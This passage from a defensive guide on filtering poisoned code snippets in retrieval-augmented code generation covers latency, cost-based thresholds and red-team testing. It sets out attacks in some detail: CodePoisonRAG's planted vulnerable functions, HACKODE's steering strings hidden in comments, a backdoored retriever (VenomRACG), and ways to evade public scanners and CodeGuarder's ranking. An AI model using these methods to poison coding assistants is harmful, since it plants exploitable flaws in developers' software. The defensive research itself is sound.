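| Language-model judge | 4–13 s or less | GPT-4.1's times on whole projects |

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports scan times for CodeShield, which runs a fast scan first and needs a slower one in about 10% of cases. In some production environments, 10% of queries took longer than 300 milliseconds. If a request retrieved three snippets and each independently had a 10% chance of taking that long, about 27% of requests would wait more than 300 milliseconds. The time limit should therefore allow for slow scans, and the filter should treat a snippet as unchecked if its scan doesn't finish in time.

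Rejected snippets add further delay if the system looks for replacements one at a time. At the judge's false positive rate, 31% of requests would need at least one more round. Scanning the top five candidates together and keeping the best three that pass is faster. If all five are clean and the errors are independent, fewer than three will pass in only 1.3% of requests. This adds two scans per request but usually no delay.

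Adding security guidance to the prompt also slows code generation. In Gadey and colleagues' test on a laptop GPU, CodeGuarder raised the average time per request from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds and the number of tokens from 1,238 to 2,236. The answers also became about three times as long, which probably explains part of the delay. A pattern scan and a classifier together would usually take less than 0.2 seconds, but a language-model judge could easily take longer than the four seconds the guidance added.

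A practical time limit is therefore about half a second for stored results, pattern rules and a small classifier on every request. The system can reserve the judge for snippets without a stored result, starting with the closest match, which the model is most likely to copy. A limit of 10 seconds per retrieval may be acceptable for an agent that works unsupervised for several minutes, but 30 retrievals would then mean up to five minutes of waiting for scans.

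### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. For 1,000 requests, the total cost is:

missed poisoned snippets × cost of a miss + lost good snippets × cost of a loss + seconds of waiting × cost of a second

False alarms, lost examples and delay are easiest to express in minutes of a developer's time. Some of the times in this example are invented. Suppose a failed generation wastes 30 minutes. Good examples raised Qwen2.5-32B's success rate by 21.6 points, so losing all of them adds about 6.5 minutes per generation on average, and losing one of three adds about 2.2.

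Gadey and colleagues found the target weakness in 79 of CodeLlama's 85 outputs with poisoned snippets and in 25 with clean ones, a difference of 64 percentage points. If the output scan catches half of these flaws and each remaining one takes 10 hours to find and repair later, missing a poisoned snippet adds about 190 minutes of work on average. A flaw that someone exploits would do far more harm.

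Suppose a judge as accurate as Lin and colleagues' adds 5 seconds to every request. Over 1,000 requests with three snippets each, developers would wait 83 minutes in total, and losing about 350 good snippets would take up about 770 more minutes of their time. The judge would save about 137 minutes on average for each poisoned snippet, so it would be worth using if more than about six of the 3,000 retrieved snippets (0.2%) were poisoned. Adding an independent second judge that runs only after a flag would lower that threshold to about two snippets, because it would prevent most of the losses of good snippets.

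Dropping a snippet makes sense if the probability that it is poisoned is higher than the harm from losing a good snippet divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from using a poisoned one. With the same figures as before, that threshold is 2.2 ÷ 192, or about 1%, so dropping flagged snippets can make sense even when 96% of them are harmless. More drastic responses need stronger evidence. Blocking everything from a publisher might deprive a team of hundreds of good examples, so a flag with a 4% chance of being right doesn't justify it.

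To apply this, a team needs the detector's scores on labelled snippets. It can take vulnerable examples from its past security fixes and ordinary ones, checked by a reviewer, from its prompt logs. The team then calculates the total cost at each threshold and chooses the threshold where it is lowest. Since the share of poisoned snippets is uncertain, the team should repeat the calculation for several values, such as 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. If a judge answers only yes or no, the team can run it several times on each snippet and vary how many "yes" votes it takes to block one.

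A detector's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this calculation. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of PromptGuard on English prompts. The old version had an AUC of 0.987, meaning it scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt 98.7% of the time. The larger model of the new version had an AUC of 0.98. But when each model's threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the old one caught 21.2% of the attacks and the new one caught 97.5%.

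Measuring such low false positive rates takes a lot of clean code. If a detector flags none of 300 clean snippets, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean about 120 false alarms in a knowledge base of 12,053 clean entries. A team that can't label enough snippets can run the detector for a few weeks without blocking anything. It can then count how many snippets each threshold would remove and have reviewers check a sample before the filter starts to affect developers.

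## Testing the filter against an attacker who adapts

Researchers usually measure a filter's recall on flaws that nobody tried to hide from it. An adaptive attacker knows which checks are in use and shapes the planted material to pass them, so recall can be much lower. The attack studies below did not test an adaptive attacker against a snippet filter, so part of this section relies on arithmetic and reasoning rather than measurement.

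### One planted function per task

Gadey and colleagues' CodePoisonRAG, published in September 2026, comes closest to the attack a snippet filter has to stop. They planted 85 functions, 65 in Java and 20 in C, among 12,053 clean ones. Each planted function contained one of ten types of weakness and suited one particular task. The simulated attacker could predict the task but knew nothing about the victim's retriever, model or defences.

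The retriever placed all 85 planted functions among the top three results for their tasks. The attack succeeded in 68 of 85 cases (0.80) on both Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, and in 79 (0.93) on Code Llama 13B. Rewording the requests barely helped, since all 85 functions stayed in the top three and the attack still succeeded in 78 cases on Code Llama. Eight requests for tasks the attacker hadn't predicted also retrieved a planted function, and six of them resulted in flawed code.

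The table shows how many of Code Llama's outputs contained the target weakness.

| Weakness | Planted function | Planted function plus CodeGuarder's advice | Clean function instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (C) | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Buffer overread or overwrite (C) | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Buffer overflow (C) | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Path traversal (Java) | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
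| Command injection (Java) | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Cross-site scripting (Java) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| SQL injection (Java) | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Code injection (Java) | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Unsafe deserialization (Java) | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Server-side request forgery (Java) | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Total | 79 of 85 | 60 of 85 | 25 of 85 |

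The last column shows roughly what a perfect filter, one that removed every planted function and nothing else, could achieve. About 25 of 85 outputs (29%) would still contain the weakness, because Code Llama also writes such flaws after seeing clean examples. The figure could differ somewhat, because this run added a clean function for each planted one, while a filter would only remove the planted one. The potential benefit seems to depend on the weakness. Planted functions accounted for nearly all the code injection but less than half of the cross-site scripting, although five or ten tasks per type are too few for precise comparisons.

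Removing the false safety claims from the planted functions' comments prevented only two of the 79 successful attacks, both of them SQL injections.

Gadey and colleagues also compared Qwen's outputs with the planted functions and their clean originals. The average similarity was 0.594 to the planted functions and 0.169 to the originals, which they interpret as a sign that the model followed the planted code. But the two scores would be almost equal if the two versions differed by only one call, as in the log-download example. So many of the planted functions probably differ from their originals much more than the published examples do, which might make them easier for a detector to recognize.

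The study tested only rewording and CodeGuarder, not a scan of the retrieved code, so it doesn't show how many of the 85 functions an analyzer or judge would catch. A check with a recall of 0.72, the figure for Lin and colleagues' judge on C code, would miss about 24 of them. With Code Llama, the missed functions would lead to about 22 flawed outputs and the other requests to about 18 more, a total of about 40 out of 85 (47%).

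Gadey and colleagues' success rate would include only the first 22, because it requires the planted function to be in the prompt. A perfect filter would reduce this rate to zero even though 29% of the outputs were still flawed. A test of a filter should therefore count every output that contains the target weakness, whatever was in the prompt.

### Adding security advice instead of removing code

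CodeGuarder, the defence from *Give LLMs a Security Course*, lets every retrieved snippet into the prompt. Beforehand, a language model summarizes thousands of past vulnerabilities, recording what the code was meant to do, what caused the flaw and how the developers fixed it. When a request arrives, a model divides it into sub-tasks, and CodeGuarder looks up the two most relevant records for each. It then adds the records for the five riskiest sub-tasks to the prompt. The paper calls this last step filtering, but it only removes vulnerability records and leaves the retrieved code in place.

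In one of the paper's examples, the retrieved function used `sprintf` and GPT-4o copied the call. When CodeGuarder added a warning about `sprintf` to the prompt, GPT-4o used `snprintf` instead, even though the prompt still contained the unsafe example.

The paper's main test used four models and four programming languages. The table gives the average share of outputs in which the benchmark's detector found no flaw.

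| Knowledge base | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8% | 73.1% |
| Five close vulnerable matches planted per request | 50.6% | 66.5% |
| Vulnerable code planted without knowing the requests | 60.1% | 73.2% |

The abstract reports a 31.53% relative improvement under the targeted attack, or about 16 percentage points, but a third of the outputs were still flawed. In the last row, the planted code hardly changed the results, so most of the gain came from avoiding flaws the models would have written anyway. A snippet filter can't prevent those flaws, which is a good reason to use advice as well.

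Results for individual weaknesses varied widely around the average. With DeepSeek-V3 under the targeted attack, CodeGuarder prevented 79% of memory-buffer errors, 44% of command injections and only 4% of path traversals. The detector relies on rules for Semgrep and Weggli, a pattern-matching tool for C and C++, so it counts flawed code as secure when the flaw matches no rule.

CodeGuarder was only partly effective against CodePoisonRAG. The attack's success rate fell to 0.71 on Code Llama, 0.60 on DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 0.40 on Qwen. CodeGuarder does not filter out any code, so 84 of the 85 planted functions still reached Code Llama's prompt.

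These results are for an attacker who didn't know about CodeGuarder. An attacker who did could try to exploit the way it ranks sub-tasks. The ranking favors weaknesses that were common in an earlier study of generated code, such as null-pointer errors, which get a weight of 0.40. Weaknesses missing from that study's list, including all seven Java weaknesses in Gadey and colleagues' test, get only 0.01. If a task has more than five sub-tasks, CodeGuarder may therefore discard the advice about the planted flaw. The results show no clear sign of this, since the attack's success on Qwen fell by half for both C and Java, but the attacker in those tests wasn't trying to exploit the ranking.

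Later work suggests broader advice may be more effective. In *Improving Secure Code Generation with Category-Aware Agentic Retrieval*, Abazar, De Carli and Tan (2026) grouped security advice into about ten categories per language, such as file handling. On the same benchmark, their method improved security by 23.57%, compared with 12.11% for CodeGuarder. They also report better resistance to poisoning, but their method leaves the retrieved code in place too, so a planted function can still influence the model.

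### Repeated attempts

A check with a recall of 0.72 misses 28% of planted snippets on average. If an attacker makes five independent attempts, the chance that the check catches all of them is 0.72⁵, or about 0.19, so at least one gets through about 81% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other recall values.

| Recall | One attempt | Five attempts | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
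| 0.54 | 46% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 0.72 | 28% | 81% | Over 99% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 5% | 18% |

Even a recall of 0.95, far above what the detectors in earlier sections achieved without a description of the flaw, gives only modest protection against an attacker who can try twenty times. Real attempts aren't fully independent, though. An analyzer would usually classify five lightly edited copies of one function the same way, so they would count as little more than one attempt. If the attacker varies the weakness and the coding style, the results come closer to the figures in the table. A snippet that gets through must also rank highly for a request, and the model must copy it, but CodePoisonRAG suggests that these steps are fairly easy to achieve with a well-matched function.

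Repeated attempts also carry a risk for the attacker. With a recall of 0.72, the check has a 99.8% chance of catching at least one of five attempts. If the team removes everything from a source after one confirmed hit, the attack succeeds only if all five snippets pass, a chance of about 0.2%. The team's response to a hit can therefore matter more than a few points of recall.

The team can easily lose this advantage. The attacker can publish each snippet from a different account, and the team has to recognize the hit as an attack, which is difficult if 96% of its flags are false alarms. Grouping flags by source, publication date and target task helps, because several suspicious functions for the same task are more informative together than separately.

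### Why a public scanner is easier to pass

An attacker can download Semgrep, Bandit or CodeQL and test planted code privately. At a recall of 0.72, the attacker would need three or four independent attempts on average to find a version that passes. The attacker publishes only that version, so the defender gets no early warning from the failed attempts. If the filter runs the same scanner with the same rules, its recall on the published code is zero, whatever its benchmark result. An attacker who can use the same model as a language-model judge can test code against it in the same way, although a private prompt makes the results less predictable.

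The scanner still limits the attacker's choices. If it flags every call to `sprintf`, for example, the attacker has to find a different flaw that suits the task. Models may copy that flaw less often, or a human reviewer may find it more easily. Even a public scanner keeps out ordinary mistakes, since careless programmers don't test their code against it. A team should therefore keep using the scanner but not treat its benchmark recall as a measure of protection against attackers.

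Private rules make it harder for an attacker to test code against the filter in advance, especially rules based on a company's own code, such as a list of approved path checks. Updating the rules also helps if the team rescans old entries after each update, because an attacker can't test code against future rules.

Keeping a filter secret protects it only as long as the attacker gets no feedback. With a public coding assistant, an attacker can plant a snippet, request the matching task and see whether the planted pattern appears in the answer. The operator should therefore not tell contributors which rule rejected their code, and can also watch for accounts that repeatedly request tasks matching recently added snippets.

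### Correct code with harmful text around it

A code scanner may miss an attack because the retrieved code has no flaw to find. *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (Zeng, Go and colleagues, 2025) describes HACKODE, an attack in which the retrieved example is correct. A comment in the example contains a short string that looks meaningless to people but steers the model toward a particular mistake. In one case, the example copied the right number of values into a buffer, but the generated code copied one too many and wrote past the buffer's end.

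Zeng and colleagues tested the HACKODE attack on four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, using 35 Stack Overflow questions that the models couldn't solve directly. The attack's average success rate was 84%, but it fell to 58% when the wording of the prompt was new. The attacker needs to know which open model the assistant uses, and the study did not test closed models.

They also tested the attack on a working coding assistant, using local web pages so that no harmful material reached the internet. They reported success rates of 82% with Mistral-7B and 70% with CodeLlama-7B. These percentages imply that the test included only the questions on which the attack had already worked, 28 for Mistral-7B and 33 for CodeLlama-7B. Out of all 35 questions, the attack succeeded on 23, or 66%, with each model.

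On Mistral, HACKODE succeeded on 80% of the questions when the string was in a comment, but on only 11% when it was part of a variable name. Removing comments that serve no clear purpose could therefore be an effective defence against HACKODE, even though removing comments did almost nothing against CodePoisonRAG. Zeng and colleagues made this comparison to choose the best position for the attack, so it doesn't show how an attacker would respond to such a filter. One obvious response would be to use readable instructions that look like a normal comment.

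The other main defence is to scan the generated code, where the flaw does appear. But a buffer calculation that is off by one element is hard for a pattern rule to find. Zeng and colleagues discuss static analysis, review by a language model and monitoring of the running program, but did not test any of these against HACKODE.

### A retriever that favors planted code

Many teams download a ready-made retriever, and an attacker can publish one with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only certain inputs activate. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack, VenomRACG, in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*. The altered retriever works normally for most requests. When a request contains a common word chosen by the attacker, such as "file", it ranks snippets that contain a particular identifier highly.

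The attacker also has to plant a few vulnerable snippets with that identifier. Li and colleagues added ten to a knowledge base of about 22,000 Python functions. At least one of these snippets reached the top ten results for 51 to 66% of the targeted requests. The backdoored retriever performed slightly better than the clean one on other requests, so ordinary performance monitoring would not have revealed the backdoor.

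Under the VenomRACG attack, 29 to 41% of GPT-4o's outputs for targeted requests were vulnerable when the prompt included ten retrieved snippets. The paper reports a rate of 18% with no attack, but the backdoor probably didn't cause the whole difference. An older attack, BadCode, got a planted snippet into the top ten for at most 4% of requests, yet 21 to 26% of GPT-4o's outputs were vulnerable. That range is probably a fairer baseline for VenomRACG than 18%.

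Li and colleagues tested three defences that look for planted snippets by their statistical patterns rather than scanning for vulnerabilities. When the attacker planted only ten snippets, the defences couldn't reliably detect any of the attacks. For the main comparison, Li and colleagues therefore planted more snippets for the older attacks, until those attacks were about as effective as VenomRACG.

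| Defence | What it looks for | VenomRACG snippets caught | BadCode snippets caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | Groups of unusual code vectors | 55–75% | 72–82% |
| Spectral Signature | Code vectors that are outliers | 0% | 4–6% |
| KillBadCode | Unusual words in the code | 55–70% | 69–100% |

KillBadCode's respectable results against VenomRACG are misleading because it never flagged the attacker's chosen words. The snippets it removed happened to contain harmless words that it also flagged in a clean knowledge base. Without that clean run, a reader could have mistaken false alarms for partial protection. The study doesn't report a false positive rate for any of the three defences.

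A vulnerability scan might do better, because the planted snippets were real vulnerable functions and the backdoor doesn't hide their flaws. But the attacker has more freedom to choose a flaw the scanner misses, since a planted snippet no longer has to match the request closely. A re-ranker from another publisher could reject snippets that don't suit the request, but Li and colleagues did not test one. A team should download the retriever from its original publisher and confirm the file's hash. It can also run a sample of common requests through a second retriever and inspect any snippet that only one of the two ranks highly.

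### Running a realistic test

A realistic test starts with a copy of the whole system, including the retriever, filter and model, isolated so that no planted material can reach developers. Testers collect two sets of requests, one that the attacks target and one of ordinary tasks with automatic tests. They send both sets through the system in each of the following runs.

| Run | Planted material | Filter | What it measures |
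|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Off | Flaws the model writes without an attack, and normal task performance |
| 2 | None | On | What the filter costs on normal tasks |
| 3 | Held-out attacks | Off | Full strength of the attacks |
| 4 | Held-out attacks | On | Protection against an attacker who doesn't know the filter |
| 5 | Attacks adapted to the filter | On | Protection against an attacker who does |
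| 6 | Attacks adapted to the filter | Off | Whether the adaptation made the attacks weaker |

Held-out attacks are ones nobody used when choosing the filter's rules, prompts or thresholds. It is better to hold out whole types of weakness and whole methods of attack than to split planted functions at random, which can leave near-copies on both sides. A team might develop its filter with planted code that contains SQL injection and path traversal, then test it with unsafe deserialization, misleading comments and the malicious package recommendations from *ImportSnare*.

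For run 5, the testers should receive the filter's rules, prompts and thresholds, and a copy they can run as often as they like. The people who built the filter should not test it, because they may overlook the same weaknesses twice. The testers should report how many versions they tried for each task and the success rate after one, five and twenty attempts. Suppose the attack succeeds in 90% of cases in run 3, 40% in run 4 and 85% in run 5. The filter would then stop most attackers who don't know about it but hardly any who do. A success rate of only 60% in both runs 5 and 6 would be more encouraging, because the filter would have forced the attacker to use a less effective snippet.

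The judge that examines the generated code must be independent of the filter. Suppose a scanner checks 100 planted snippets and blocks 54, and the model copies the flaws in the other 46. If the same scanner then judges the generated code, it will probably miss those flaws again and give an attack success rate near zero.

Li and colleagues' backdoor study shows how much the measured rate of vulnerable code can depend on the judge. Two experienced reviewers examined 100 of GPT-4o's outputs, and the published percentages imply that they found 52 vulnerable. Bandit caught 11 of those and wrongly flagged 3 safe outputs, for a rate of 14%. A language-model judge caught 37 and wrongly flagged 11, for a rate of 48%. It misjudged 26 outputs, but its rate was close to the reviewers' because the 11 false alarms offset most of its 15 misses. Where possible, a team should run a working exploit against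 the generated code, as Yu and colleagues did, and have people label a sample of the rest.

The team should report attack success and normal task performance from the same version of the filter at the same threshold. Otherwise it could quote attack results from a strict setting and task results from a lenient one. A filter that rejects everything stops every planted snippet, but it also removes the benefit of retrieval. *Give LLMs a Security Course* reports both kinds of result for CodeGuarder, which slightly raised the share of programs that passed their tests. But those programs were written for short standalone exercises from other benchmarks, so they don't show whether the code from the poisoning test worked.

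It also helps to record where each attack failed. The planted snippet may not have been retrieved, the filter may have blocked it, or the model may have ignored it. Two filters can have the same final result even if one blocked far more snippets than the other. If the model ignored most of the planted snippets, the filter contributed little to the result, and a newer model or a better-written snippet could change it.

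Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. With 85 tasks, a measured success rate of 0.71 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Even if no attack succeeded in 85 tasks, the true rate could be as high as 3.5%. Results for a single type of weakness are even less certain, since an attack that works 75% of the time will succeed in all ten of ten cases about once in 18 tests.

The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the retriever or the filter's rules. Each repeat needs some new attacks, because attacks that have already led to a change in the filter are no longer held out.
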